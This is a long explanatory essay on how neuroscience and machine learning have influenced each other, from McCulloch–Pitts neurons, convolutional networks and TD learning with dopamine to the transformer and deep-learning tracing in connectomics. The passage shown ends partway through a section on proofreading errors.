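# How neuroscience tools and machine learning progress have fed each other

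## What passes between the two fields, and how a transfer can be shown

Neuroscience is the study of brains and nervous systems. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that builds programs by training them on examples, whereas older methods relied on programmers to write the rules. The two fields have been in contact since 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the nerve cell as a logic gate. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt built on that model to make the perceptron, a machine that learned from data. Neuroscientists now use machine learning to trace the wiring of brains and decode recordings of their activity. Some machine-learning researchers look to brains for designs, ways of inspecting their models, and training data.

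Researchers disagree about how much each field has contributed to the other. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, says that the major leaps in AI "share a common origin: neuroscience". *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) concludes that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain while "ideas flowed mostly in the other direction". Both papers discuss the same famous episodes, so at least part of the disagreement must be about what counts as a contribution.

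A transfer is a tool, idea, dataset or method of analysis from one field that changes results in the other. The coupling between the fields is the overall strength of these transfers in a given period. It must be judged separately in each direction, because neuroscience could depend heavily on machine learning while machine learning used almost nothing from neuroscience.

### Brains and how to measure them

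A neuron is a cell that communicates by electrical pulses. It receives signals from other neurons, and when the combined input is strong enough it fires a pulse, called a spike, that lasts about a thousandth of a second. The spike travels down a fibre to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, many with thousands of synapses. Synapses grow stronger or weaker with experience, and most neuroscientists think much of learning consists of these changes.

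No instrument captures all of this at once. Researchers need electron microscopy to see the wiring, because the gap at a synapse is only about 20 billionths of a metre wide and ordinary light microscopes blur anything that small. They stain a piece of dead tissue with heavy metals, image it in extremely thin layers, and follow each cell from one layer to the next. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them that doesn't include their activity.

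Recording the activity of single cells requires living tissue and, usually, an opening in the skull. An electrode is a fine conductor that picks up the spikes of neurons close to its tip. The Neuropixels probe, a silicon needle with hundreds of recording sites, has multiplied the number of cells researchers can record, and Zador and colleagues say that tens of thousands of neurons can be recorded at once across several brain areas. Calcium imaging relies on the calcium that rushes into a neuron when it fires. Researchers give an animal's neurons a protein that glows in the presence of calcium and film them through a microscope. They can tell the cells apart and see where each one is, but the glow fades too slowly to separate spikes that come close together.

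Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in people's brains, for instance to find the source of epileptic seizures. Researchers have to measure nearly everyone else's brain from outside the head. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds. It measures these changes in cubes of tissue two or three millimetres across, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages at the scalp with millisecond timing, but the skull blurs the signal, making its source hard to locate. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the scalp and, like fMRI, tracks blood oxygen. The equipment is cheap and portable, but it measures only the outer layer of the brain.

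The most detailed brain recordings come mostly from mice, flies and monkeys, which cannot read, while recordings of people reading paragraphs are mostly coarse. A claim that a model "matches the brain" is therefore always a claim about one kind of measurement, and is subject to that measurement's limits.

### Artificial networks

An artificial neural network keeps very little of the biology. Each unit takes in numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up with a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f:

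y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The weights correspond to synapses, and the output y goes to other units. A typical f returns zero for any negative sum and returns positive sums unchanged, which roughly imitates a neuron's threshold. The pattern of outputs that an input produces across the units is the network's representation of that input. Neuroscientists use the same word for the pattern of activity that a sight or sound produces in a brain.

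Training means finding good weights. The network makes a guess, a formula called the loss, L, scores how wrong the guess was, and calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

η sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and η is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.48. Training a large model repeats this update for billions of weights over enormous numbers of examples.

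Two network designs come up repeatedly. A convolutional network, designed for images, slides one small grid of weights over every position, so a detector for vertical edges works anywhere in the image. A three-by-three grid needs only nine weights, while a single unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224 black-and-white image needs 50,176. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, works on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, it uses a calculation called attention, which scores how relevant every token is to every other and updates each token's representation with an average of the others, weighted by those scores.

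Developers seldom train a model from scratch. In fine-tuning, they take a model that has finished its main training and continue gradient descent on a smaller, more specific dataset. Brain recordings would usually enter a modern model this way, because every collection of recordings is far smaller than the text and image datasets used to train large models.

### Four things that can cross

Tools are the easiest transfers to recognise. DeepLabCut, for example, tracks the movements of animals in video, so researchers don't have to mark the positions of paws and snouts by hand. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI*, an essay on the history of the field in an online neuroscience magazine, uses DeepLabCut as its example of AI for data analysis. It adds that many people don't count such programs as "NeuroAI" because other sciences use AI in much the same way. That is a reasonable way to define a research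 field, but an account of what neuroscience has gained should also cover these programs, because a generic tool can still change what a laboratory is able to find out.

The convolutional network is the standard example of an idea that passed from neuroscience to machine learning. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex, the part of the brain's surface that handles sight, and found some that respond to simple features at particular places in view. Kunihiko Fukushima based an artificial network on their findings in 1980, and Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a practical version on handwritten digits in 1989.

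Data can also pass between the fields. The roadmap *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes fine-tuning AI systems on brain data. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), Ankit Patel of Baylor College of Medicine suggested building "responsomes" and using them to pretrain vision models. A responsome would be a very large model of the brain that maps many stimuli to the neural responses they produce. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* reports that researchers already use FlyWire, a wiring map (connectome) of the fruit fly, in studies of neuromorphic computing, the design of chips that imitate nervous systems.

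Methods of analysis also pass between the fields, though this is less visible from outside. Neuroscientists widely use representational similarity analysis, which *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023) describes as a way to relate neural, behavioural and computational representations of the same stimuli. Suppose a person in a scanner and a network both receive pictures of a cat, a dog and a lorry. The researcher calculates how much the person's brain activity patterns differ between cat and dog, cat and lorry, and dog and lorry, and gets perhaps 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8. The researcher then does the same for the network, and the correlation between the two lists is the similarity score. With 100 pictures, there are 4,950 pairs to compare. The method's main attraction is that researchers don't have to decide which unit in the network corresponds to which neuron.

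A single piece of work can fall under more than one of these headings. Machine learning took the idea of convolutional networks from vision research. From about 2013, James DiCarlo's group at MIT brought the networks back to vision research by training them to recognise objects and then using them as models of the monkey visual system.

### Two meanings of "alignment"

Similarity scores of this kind have given the word "alignment" a second meaning. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, use the term representational alignment for how closely the representations of different systems, whether brains or machines, match. Work between neuroscience and AI usually compares a model with brain recordings. Value alignment, the older concern in AI safety, is about whether an AI system does what people intend and would endorse.

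A model can resemble the brain without reflecting what people want. Object-recognition networks like those DiCarlo described at the National Academies workshop have internal activity that lines up well with recordings from the visual system, but they contain nothing about what anyone wants. Such a network would be equally similar to the brain whether its owner used it to sort holiday photographs or to pick a dissident out of street-camera footage. The reverse is just as common. A spam filter that counts suspicious words may do exactly what its user wants, within its narrow task, while representing language in a way no brain does.

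There are still reasons to suspect a connection. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) argue that what people value depends on the concepts they use to understand a situation, so a machine that lacks those concepts will misread their values. They study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine infers what someone wants from how they act. In an invented example, a robot with no concept of a flower bed watches a gardener walk around one and concludes that the gardener likes long routes.

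Some experimental evidence points the same way. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) tested classical algorithms, language-embedding models and large language models, and found a strong positive correlation between representational alignment and performance at learning human values. Models with more human-like representations also made fewer unsafe choices while learning. But the study bases representational alignment on judgements of how similar things are, rather than on brain recordings. A model could also learn what people value without acting on it.

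The relation between representation and behaviour is not consistently positive. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite work in which better object-recognition models often agreed less with human judgements. They also cite Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths, who found that models with very high or very low representational alignment learned new tasks from a few examples better than models with moderate alignment. So evidence that a training method raises similarity to the brain does not establish an effect on value alignment, which must be measured separately.

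### Three tests of a claimed transfer

Claims of influence are easy to make in both fields, and grant applications encourage them. Three tests help to assess them: whether the transfer has a documented origin, whether the result is worse without it, and by how much.

A documented origin means a traceable path from one field to the other, with the dates in the right order. This standard can be hard to meet. Zador and colleagues' examples include the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expects and the reward it gets, which Wolfram Schultz found in the activity of dopamine neurons. But they also say that Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, the computer scientists who built learning algorithms around the same quantity, formalised it independently, and Gershman adds that the dopamine findings came later. The algorithms may draw on psychologists' studies of animal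 learning, but they cannot have drawn on the later dopamine recordings.

Even when a borrowing is well documented, the borrowed part may not be why the method worked. Gershman grants that vision research inspired convolutional networks, but points out that their sliding grid assumes identical detectors everywhere in the image, while Hubel and Wiesel recorded cells whose preferred regions varied in size and shape. That assumption contradicted the biology, yet it cut the number of weights and made the networks practical. Only a comparison with and without the borrowed part can show whether it mattered. For historical cases this is usually impossible, since nobody can repeat the research of the 1980s without Hubel and Wiesel's influence.

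The comparison is possible for new work. In an ablation, researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it performs. A shuffled control is a more demanding version for brain data. Suppose a model improves after fine-tuning on fMRI scans. The researchers repeat the training with the same scans but scramble which scan belongs to which stimulus. If the model improves just as much, the information in the brain data contributed nothing, and the improvement came from something generic, such as the extra training or the stabilizing effect a little noise can have on a network.

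The size of a gain should be measured in a unit that matters outside the experiment, such as hours of labour saved or errors avoided, and compared with a fair alternative. Patel told the National Academies workshop that engineers no longer need insights from neuroscience experiments to build powerful models, only more data and processing power. If that is right, a brain-derived gain of two percentage points should be compared with the gain from the same money spent on ordinary data and computing, a baseline that many comparisons omit.

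The kinds of evidence on offer differ in which of these tests they can pass.

| Evidence | Documented origin | Worse without it | Measured size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical record | Yes | No | No |
| Engineering benchmark | Seldom in doubt | Only if it also scores a version without the transfer | Yes |
| Prediction of brain activity | No | No | Size of the resemblance only |
| Controlled training experiment | Known from the design | Yes | Yes, for the models and tasks in the experiment |
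| Counts of papers and citations | In part | No | Size of the traffic only |

Benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with a fixed scoring rule, work best as evidence when the transfer is a tool. Tracing software clearly came from machine learning, and the open question is how much human work it replaces. Prediction of brain activity is the kind of evidence most likely to mislead. A network's representations can predict recordings from the visual cortex even if the network took nothing from the brain, because engineers and evolution may have reached similar solutions to the same problem. Gershman regards such convergence as a useful hint that an algorithm is on the right track, which is a weaker claim than saying that a transfer occurred.

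Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analysed citations between the two fields in The Transmitter's *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (2026). He found that most of what neuroscience takes from AI is tools, while much of what AI takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. A citation is some evidence of where an idea came from, but a paper may cite Hubel and Wiesel out of courtesy, and a researcher who changes fields can bring along an idea that never appears in a reference list. Citations also don't show whether the borrowed material improved the work.

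## The historical record: which ideas in AI came from brain research

*Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) made the best-known case that AI owes its main methods to the study of brains. Demis Hassabis was a neuroscientist who studied memory and imagination before he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. The article traces two of DeepMind's main tools to neuroscience: deep learning, which trains networks of many layers, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (Zador, Escola and colleagues, 2022) went further and called neuroscience "an essential driver" of progress in AI. Its 27 authors include Yann LeCun, who made convolutional networks practical.

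In a 2024 article, the Harvard psychologist Samuel Gershman re-examined the same episodes and found that ideas had flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. His earlier view was more balanced. In his 2017 lecture *Building Machines that Learn and Think Like People*, he gave two examples of AI changing neuroscience, but noted that the computer scientists behind both had started from biology. Murray states the sceptical view more bluntly in *The promise of NeuroAI*, arguing that engineers solve the hard problems and neuroscientists then use the solutions to build theories of the brain.

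Part of the disagreement is over what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues use the word in its widest sense, including psychology and studies of behaviour. By that definition, an algorithm based on how Pavlov's dogs learned counts as coming from neuroscience, even if its inventors never looked at a brain recording. Someone deciding whether to fund a brain-recording laboratory would need a narrower definition.

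### Neurons that compute and learn

The oldest and best-documented idea that AI took from brain research is the model of a neuron as a unit that fires when its inputs reach a threshold. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described it in a 1943 paper. A unit with two inputs and a threshold of two fires only when both inputs are on, which is the logical operation AND. With a threshold of one, it computes OR. John von Neumann's 1945 report on the architecture of the modern computer cites only their paper, according to The Transmitter's history of the field.

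McCulloch and Pitts's network could not learn. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a connection strengthens when the cells on both sides of it are active together, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, also a psychologist, gave the perceptron adjustable connections. He described it in his paper's title as a model of how the brain stores and organises information. In a 2024 interview with Paul Middlebrooks, *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador said that computing with many elements joined by variable connections was a more fundamental example of an idea from brain research than convolutional networks. Engineers might have found this idea on their own, but the people who did find it were trying to explain brains.

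Backpropagation, the method that trains those connections in modern networks, has a much weaker claim to a biological origin. It calculates the slope of the loss for every weight by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output, layer by layer. Hassabis and colleagues rightly credit a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists in the 1980s with first seeing what it meant for theories of intelligence, but the group did not discover the procedure by studying the brain.

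For years many neuroscientists doubted that brains could run backpropagation. It seemed to need feedback connections with exactly the same strengths as the forward ones, and synapses that respond to errors made many layers away. Researchers have since started from the engineers' algorithm and looked for ways the brain might run it. They have shown that fixed, random feedback connections can be enough, and some are designing versions that use only information available at the synapse.

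### Convolutional networks

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered partly by accident that cells in the visual cortex can respond to lines at specific angles. In 1958 they were showing light and dark spots to a cat, but the cells in its visual cortex did not respond. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research, they had spent several hours on a single cell when they inserted a glass slide with a black dot and the cell "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel recalled. The cell was responding to the faint line that the edge of the slide cast on the cat's retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the line had a particular tilt.

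Hubel and Wiesel sorted the cells they found into two types. A simple cell responds to an edge with a certain tilt at a fixed place. A complex cell also prefers a certain tilt, but the edge can fall anywhere within a larger region. They proposed a wiring scheme to explain the difference. In this scheme, a simple cell receives input from several cells that respond to spots along a line, so it responds best to a line with that tilt. A complex cell receives input from several simple cells with the same preferred tilt but neighbouring positions, so it responds wherever the line falls among them. *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* rebuilds this scheme with artificial neurons.

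Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked at the research laboratories of NHK, Japan's public broadcaster, turned this scheme into a working network in *Neocognitron* (1980). He hoped that a model that recognised patterns as people do would give a clue to how the brain does it. He also wanted to fix a fault in the character-reading machines of the time, most of which failed when a letter was out of position. His network alternates layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, with layers of "C-cells", modelled on complex ones. A C-cell responds strongly if at least one S-cell in its patch does, so a small shift in a letter's position changes which S-cell responds but not the C-cell's output. Cells in each successive layer cover more of the image, until a single C-cell in the last layer covers all of it.

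Fukushima acknowledged the limits of the biological evidence for his model. He wrote that Hubel and Wiesel's hierarchy did not hold in its original form, because some fibres bypass the simple cells and run straight to the complex ones. He based the upper layers on a few reports of monkey cells that responded to shapes such as triangles or the outline of a hand.

Weight sharing had even less support. Fukushima arranged the S-cells in planes and gave every cell in a plane the same input weights, applied at a different position. During learning, the network picks a strongly responding cell, strengthens that cell's connections and makes the same change to every other cell in the plane. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses do this, and a synapse has no obvious way to copy its strength to cells elsewhere in the cortex. Real cells also vary, as Gershman points out, and the cortex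 devotes far more cells to the centre of gaze than to the edges. Both facts count against identical detectors.

Yet weight sharing is what made the method affordable. Take one filter with 5 × 5 weights and a bias (the constant b), which produces an output map of 28 × 28 positions:

With sharing: 5 × 5 + 1 = 26 parameters

Without sharing: 28 × 28 × 26 = 20,384 parameters

Sharing weights also lets a network learn more from each training image. The slope for a shared weight sums contributions from all 784 positions, rather than from just one as it would for an unshared weight. The network that LeCun and colleagues trained to read handwritten postcodes in 1989 had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 free parameters. They used backpropagation, which Fukushima had not.

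The alternating layers came from neuroscience, as did the idea that each successive layer should respond to a larger area of the image. Fukushima himself added the assumption that the same feature detectors could be reused across the whole image, which reduced how much the network had to learn. This works because an edge looks much the same anywhere in a picture. Zador and colleagues suggest that the decades between Hubel and Wiesel's discovery and the networks' wide use may reflect a shortage of researchers trained in both fields. Data and hardware probably explain more of the delay. The network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012 was close in design to LeCun's, but its developers had about 1.2 million labelled photographs and fast graphics processors.

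### Temporal-difference learning and dopamine

A program that learns from rewards has to cope with rewards that arrive late. Temporal-difference (TD) learning gives each situation, or state, s, a value V(s), which is the total reward the learner expects from that point on. After each step to a new state s′, the learner calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received on that step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. The learner then corrects its old estimate by a fraction α of the error:

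V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

It doesn't have to wait for the final outcome, because the next prediction stands in for it.

Suppose a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment, a pause follows, and then an animal gets a drop of juice with a reward value of 1. Suppose also that γ = 1, α = 0.5, and all values start at zero. On the first trial, the first error comes when the juice arrives, with δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, which raises the pause's value to 0.5. On the second trial, the step from tone to pause gives δ = 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, which raises the tone's value to 0.25, and the juice gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. On the third trial, the onset of the tone also produces an error, because the tone now has a value and nothing predicted it.

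| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error from tone to pause | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| After many trials | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After many trials, juice withheld | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. The cells fired when juice came unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a cue predicted juice, they fired at the cue and no longer at the juice, and if the juice failed to come, their firing dropped at the moment it was due. In *Science* in 1997, Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague described how this pattern closely resembled the error signal in temporal-difference (TD) learning. Richard Sutton had already published the general TD algorithm in 1988, and he and Andrew Barto had published a forerunner in 1981.

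Sutton and Barto drew instead on experiments with animals. Hassabis and colleagues point to second-order conditioning, in which an animal comes to value a cue because it predicts another cue, even though the first cue was never paired directly with the reward. Similarly, the tone in the example above gets its first value from the pause. Gershman also says that Pavlovian conditioning directly inspired Sutton and Barto. There was a precedent in computing too, as Sutton named Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts-playing program as the earliest use of a TD method. Zador and colleagues (2022) credit "animal behavior and neural activity" with inspiring reinforcement learning. The influence of animal behaviour is well documented, but the most famous findings about neural activity came after TD methods had been developed.

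Since 1997, ideas have mostly moved from AI to neuroscience. In 2017, Marc Bellemare, Will Dabney and Rémi Munos of DeepMind published distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the distribution of possible rewards, whereas ordinary TD learning learns only the average. The method raised scores on Atari video games. In a 2020 *Nature* paper, Dabney and colleagues tested whether dopamine neurons do something similar.

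In the version they tested, units differ in how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. Suppose a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 10. If a unit learns three times as fast from positive errors as from negative ones, its prediction V settles where 3 × (10 − V) = V, which gives V = 7.5. A unit with the opposite bias settles at 2.5, and a balanced unit at 5. A reward of 6 then produces a negative error in the first unit and a positive error in the other two. In recordings from mice, Dabney and colleagues found that the reward size at which a dopamine neuron switched from reduced to increased firing also differed from cell to cell. From the cells' combined responses, they could roughly reconstruct the range of rewards the mice had been getting.

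Some neuroscientists reject the TD account of dopamine. Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed in 2022 that dopamine supports a different kind of learning, in which an animal works backwards from a reward to its likely cause, and they reported experiments in mice that fitted this idea better. Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues, including Gershman, replied in 2025 that TD learning can explain dopamine responses in experiments of this kind if the model has the right set of states. The reply is plausible, but a good fit is weaker evidence when the modeller has more freedom to choose the states. The dispute doesn't affect the engineering, since a backgammon program built on TD learning would play just as well if dopamine did something else.

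### Experience replay and dropout

DeepMind's Atari-playing program, which first appeared in 2013, stores moments of past play and learns from random samples of them, a method called experience replay. This lets the program learn more from each moment and breaks up long runs of similar experience, which would make training unstable. Hassabis and colleagues say the method was "directly inspired" by theories that the hippocampus records events quickly and replays them during sleep or rest, so that the rest of the cortex can learn them gradually. The earliest work they cite for this is from 1995 and 1996.

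Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, had already published experience replay under that name in 1992. Lin's reason was practical. Learning by trial and error is slow, and a program that discards each experience after one use is wasteful. DeepMind's 2013 paper cites Lin for the technique, though Hassabis's knowledge of the hippocampus may well have encouraged the team to try Lin's method.

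Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, so that no unit can depend on particular other units. Accounts disagree about which part of biology it came from. Hassabis and colleagues trace it to the irregular firing of neurons, while The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* links it to synapses that fail to transmit. Geoffrey Hinton's group, which invented dropout, used a comparison from biology but not from neuroscience. In its 2012 and 2014 papers, the group compared dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes and so favours genes that work well in many combinations.

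Elastic weight consolidation, a method DeepMind published in 2017, has a better claim to have come from brain research. Networks tend to forget an old task when they learn a new one. Experiments in mice had shown that some synapses grow during learning and stay enlarged while the animal learns other things. The method similarly slows changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task. Its developers named the brain research as their inspiration, although the method has been far less influential than convolutional networks.

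### The transformer

The transformer, the most important design in current AI, is the worst fit for the strong claim that AI's ideas came from brain research. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, in a paper on machine translation.

The Transmitter's essay lists several ways in which it differs from a brain. Brain circuits are full of loops, so activity from a moment ago affects what happens next. A standard transformer has no such loops. It takes in a whole sequence of tokens at once, with a numerical tag for each token's position, and when it writes, it keeps track of its own words by adding them to its input. Its central calculation is also hard to map onto neurons. An ordinary unit multiplies each incoming activity by a stored weight, but attention multiplies two sets of activities together:

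score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the network has just calculated from tokens i and j.

The transformer's attention mechanism came from work on machine translation. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced attention there in 2014 so that a network would not have to compress a whole sentence into one fixed list of numbers. Bahdanau later recalled thinking of how his eyes had moved between two texts in translation exercises at school, which is a psychological observation in a sense but did not require laboratory research. He also said that Bengio had suggested the name "attention", which implies a debt to psychology, late in the writing. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the brain's attention mechanisms "loosely inspired" attention-based networks. There is a good case for this in some earlier vision programs, which processed one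 part of an image at a time, as an eye does.

Zador, one of the strongest advocates of brain-inspired AI, conceded to Middlebrooks that transformers are "almost a counterexample" to the field's successes. He said they do well because they suit graphics processors, which perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. A network with loops has to process a sentence word by word, whereas a transformer can train on every position in parallel. Zador also admitted that, until he tried ChatGPT, he had insisted no language model would be any good without a grounding in the physical world.

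The mood among AI researchers had changed by then. Adam Marblestone, in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, calls the Atari program "perhaps the high-water mark of brain-inspired optimism". By about 2020, he writes, many in AI had accepted what Sutton called the "bitter lesson", that simple, general methods with enough data and computing power beat hand-crafted detail, whether or not that detail came from the brain. Sutton drew this lesson even though he had himself built an algorithm on the psychology of animal learning. Kim Stachenfeld, a researcher at DeepMind and Columbia University, told Middlebrooks in another 2024 interview that neuroscience-inspired AI is "not really super what's going on" (*Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*).

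### Convergence and the case for the defence

Gershman's alternative is to treat convergence between engineering and the brain as a hint that an algorithm is on the right track. This argument needs less historical support because it holds whether the engineering or the neuroscience came first. TD learning and dopamine are the obvious example. Hassabis and colleagues make nearly the same argument under the name of "validation". They add that if a method falls short in machines but turns out to be central to the brain, engineers should try harder to make it work.

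An algorithm's resemblance to the brain may be mildly encouraging, but how much it tells us depends on how much more often good algorithms resemble the brain than poor ones do. For some years, vision models did become more brain-like as they improved. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) found on three benchmarks that as models reach or pass human accuracy, their similarity to primate perception and neural activity levels off and in some cases falls. A lack of resemblance is also a poor reason to give up on a method. Engineers would have lost a great deal if they had dropped backpropagation or the transformer because neither had a known counterpart in the brain.

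Sceptics often compare AI with aviation. In a passage that Gershman quotes from their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig say that people succeeded in flying when they stopped imitating birds and turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics. Zador answers, in the interview with Middlebrooks, that whether to imitate nature depends on what you want to build. A Boeing 747 can carry tons of cargo across an ocean, but anyone who wanted a machine to fly quietly through a forest and snatch a fish out of the water would do well to study birds. He argues that researchers who want a machine that can do anything a person can do are trying to build the bird. Hassabis and colleagues add that few of the vast range of possible designs are likely to work, and that the human brain is the only existing proof that intelligence of this kind is possible.

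This is a reasonable case for studying brains, but the transformer fits it poorly. Engineers built machines that converse and write essays without first finding out how people do these things. Hassabis and colleagues offer a better defence in their conclusion, where they concede that neuroscience has rarely supplied complete solutions and has more often raised questions and provided "initial leads". A lead can save years of work and leave hardly any trace in the finished program, so the claim is believable but very hard to check.

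Even researchers who defend neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI think such ideas have become rarer. Zador and colleagues wrote in 2022 that exchange between the fields was "far less common than in the past" and that the guidance AI still took from neuroscience often rested on decades-old findings. They regard this as a missed opportunity. An engineer could just as well conclude that AI adopted the general principles early and that most of what remains is biological detail. Marblestone responds that machine learning has largely mastered architectures and learning rules but has barely explored training signals, the innate rewards and goals that determine what an animal learns. We can't tell from the historical record whether he is right, but experiments could settle it by adding such signals to a model and then removing them.

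## Benchmarks: deep learning in the mapping of brain wiring

It is easier to measure how much machine learning has helped neuroscience than the reverse. In connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, researchers can count the mistakes a program makes and the hours people spend correcting them. People traced the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by hand in the 1970s and 1980s, and the map took over ten years, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. In September 2026 a consortium published a map of the about 166,000 neurons in the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord. Deep learning did most of the tracing, and much of the human work was finding and fixing its errors.

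### Slicing, imaging and alignment

To prepare a brain for electron microscopy, technicians soak it in fixatives, which lock its proteins in place, then in heavy metals, which make the cell membranes appear dark, and finally in a resin that sets hard. Gillet, Sayre and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-resolution imaging and analysis pipeline for comparative circuit reconstruction in insects*, found that a third of the usual concentration of fixative preserved insect brains better. They suspect that the full-strength solution hardens the outside of a sample first, which stops it from reaching the middle. The stained block is opaque, so they scanned it with X-rays to find the region they wanted and to reject samples with cracks. They then trimmed it to a cubic millimetre at most, the limit for their microscope. The microscope images the face of the block, shaves off a thin layer and images the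 newly exposed face.

*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes how a machine cut roughly a cubic millimetre of mouse brain into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres (billionths of a metre) thick, before imaging began. People watched the machine in shifts around the clock for 12 days, ready to stop it at once, because losing several sections in a row would interrupt every axon (a neuron's long output fibre) that passed through them. Five automated microscopes then ran for about six months and produced 2 petabytes (2,000 terabytes) of images.

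Alignment turns those images into a solid volume. The part of the MICrONS tissue that the team analysed was imaged in about 95 million tiles. Software stitches the tiles of each section together, then lines each section up with its neighbours, correcting for the way thin slices stretch and fold. The thinnest axons are less than 100 nanometres across, so a small misalignment can put one axon where its neighbour should be. The team had to change the knife partway through the cutting and ended up with two volumes, which it segmented separately.

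Gillet and colleagues saved time by scanning a whole brain region at 40 to 50 nanometres, enough to follow the main branches, and only selected compartments at the 8 to 12 nanometres needed for synapses. This was 4.5 times faster on average. The method depends on the region they chose, an insect navigation centre where the same circuit repeats many times, so a few samples can represent the rest. The editors and reviewers at *eLife* also noted that the article gives no error rates or proofreading times, so the saving in human labour is uncertain.

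### Tracing cells and finding synapses

Segmentation means assigning every voxel, or three-dimensional pixel, to the cell it belongs to. In one common approach, a convolutional network estimates how likely each pair of neighbouring voxels is to lie in the same cell, and a second program uses these estimates to group the voxels into cells. The network is often a U-Net, a design originally made for microscope images.

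A flood-filling network traces one cell at a time. Michał Januszewski and colleagues at Google published the method in 2018, and it works as follows:

1. The program picks a seed, a voxel that probably lies well inside a cell.
2. The network receives a small box of the image around the seed, 33 × 33 × 17 voxels in the original version. It also receives a second box of the same size with the current estimate, for each voxel, that it belongs to this cell. The estimate starts at 0.95 for the seed and 0.05 everywhere else.
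3. The network outputs a revised set of estimates.
4. Wherever the estimate near a face of the box is above 0.9, the box moves in that direction and the network runs again, keeping the estimates it has already made.
5. When there is nowhere left to move, the filled voxels become one segment, and the program picks a new seed in unclaimed tissue.

The second box lets the network use the shape it has filled so far, as well as the image, when a membrane is faint. In a test on zebra finch brain, the method traced an average of 1.1 millimetres of fibre before making an error, about ten times farther than earlier methods on the same images. It also needed far more computing, because the network passes over the same tissue many times.

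Even flood-filling networks split neurons into fragments. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) reports that they divided the male fly's nervous system into roughly 90 million segments, hundreds of times the number of neurons.

Other networks find the synapses by learning to recognise the cluster of tiny chemical-filled sacs on the sending side and the dark thickening on the receiving side. A single sending site in a fly usually faces several receiving cells, and the software has to find each of them. It then assigns both sides of every synapse to segments, so tracing errors carry over into the wiring diagram. Few laboratories can run the whole sequence, because the programs are scattered, badly maintained or proprietary. *Catena* (Mohinta, Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues, 2026) combines open versions of these programs in one package, which also infers which chemical each neuron releases.

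### Why people still have to check

Automatic tracing goes wrong in two ways. A split error cuts one neuron into two, and the synapses on the detached piece are lost from the wiring diagram. A merge error joins two neurons into one, which then appears to have the connections of both. Merge errors usually take longer to repair, so developers often tune segmentation software to avoid them and accept more splits.

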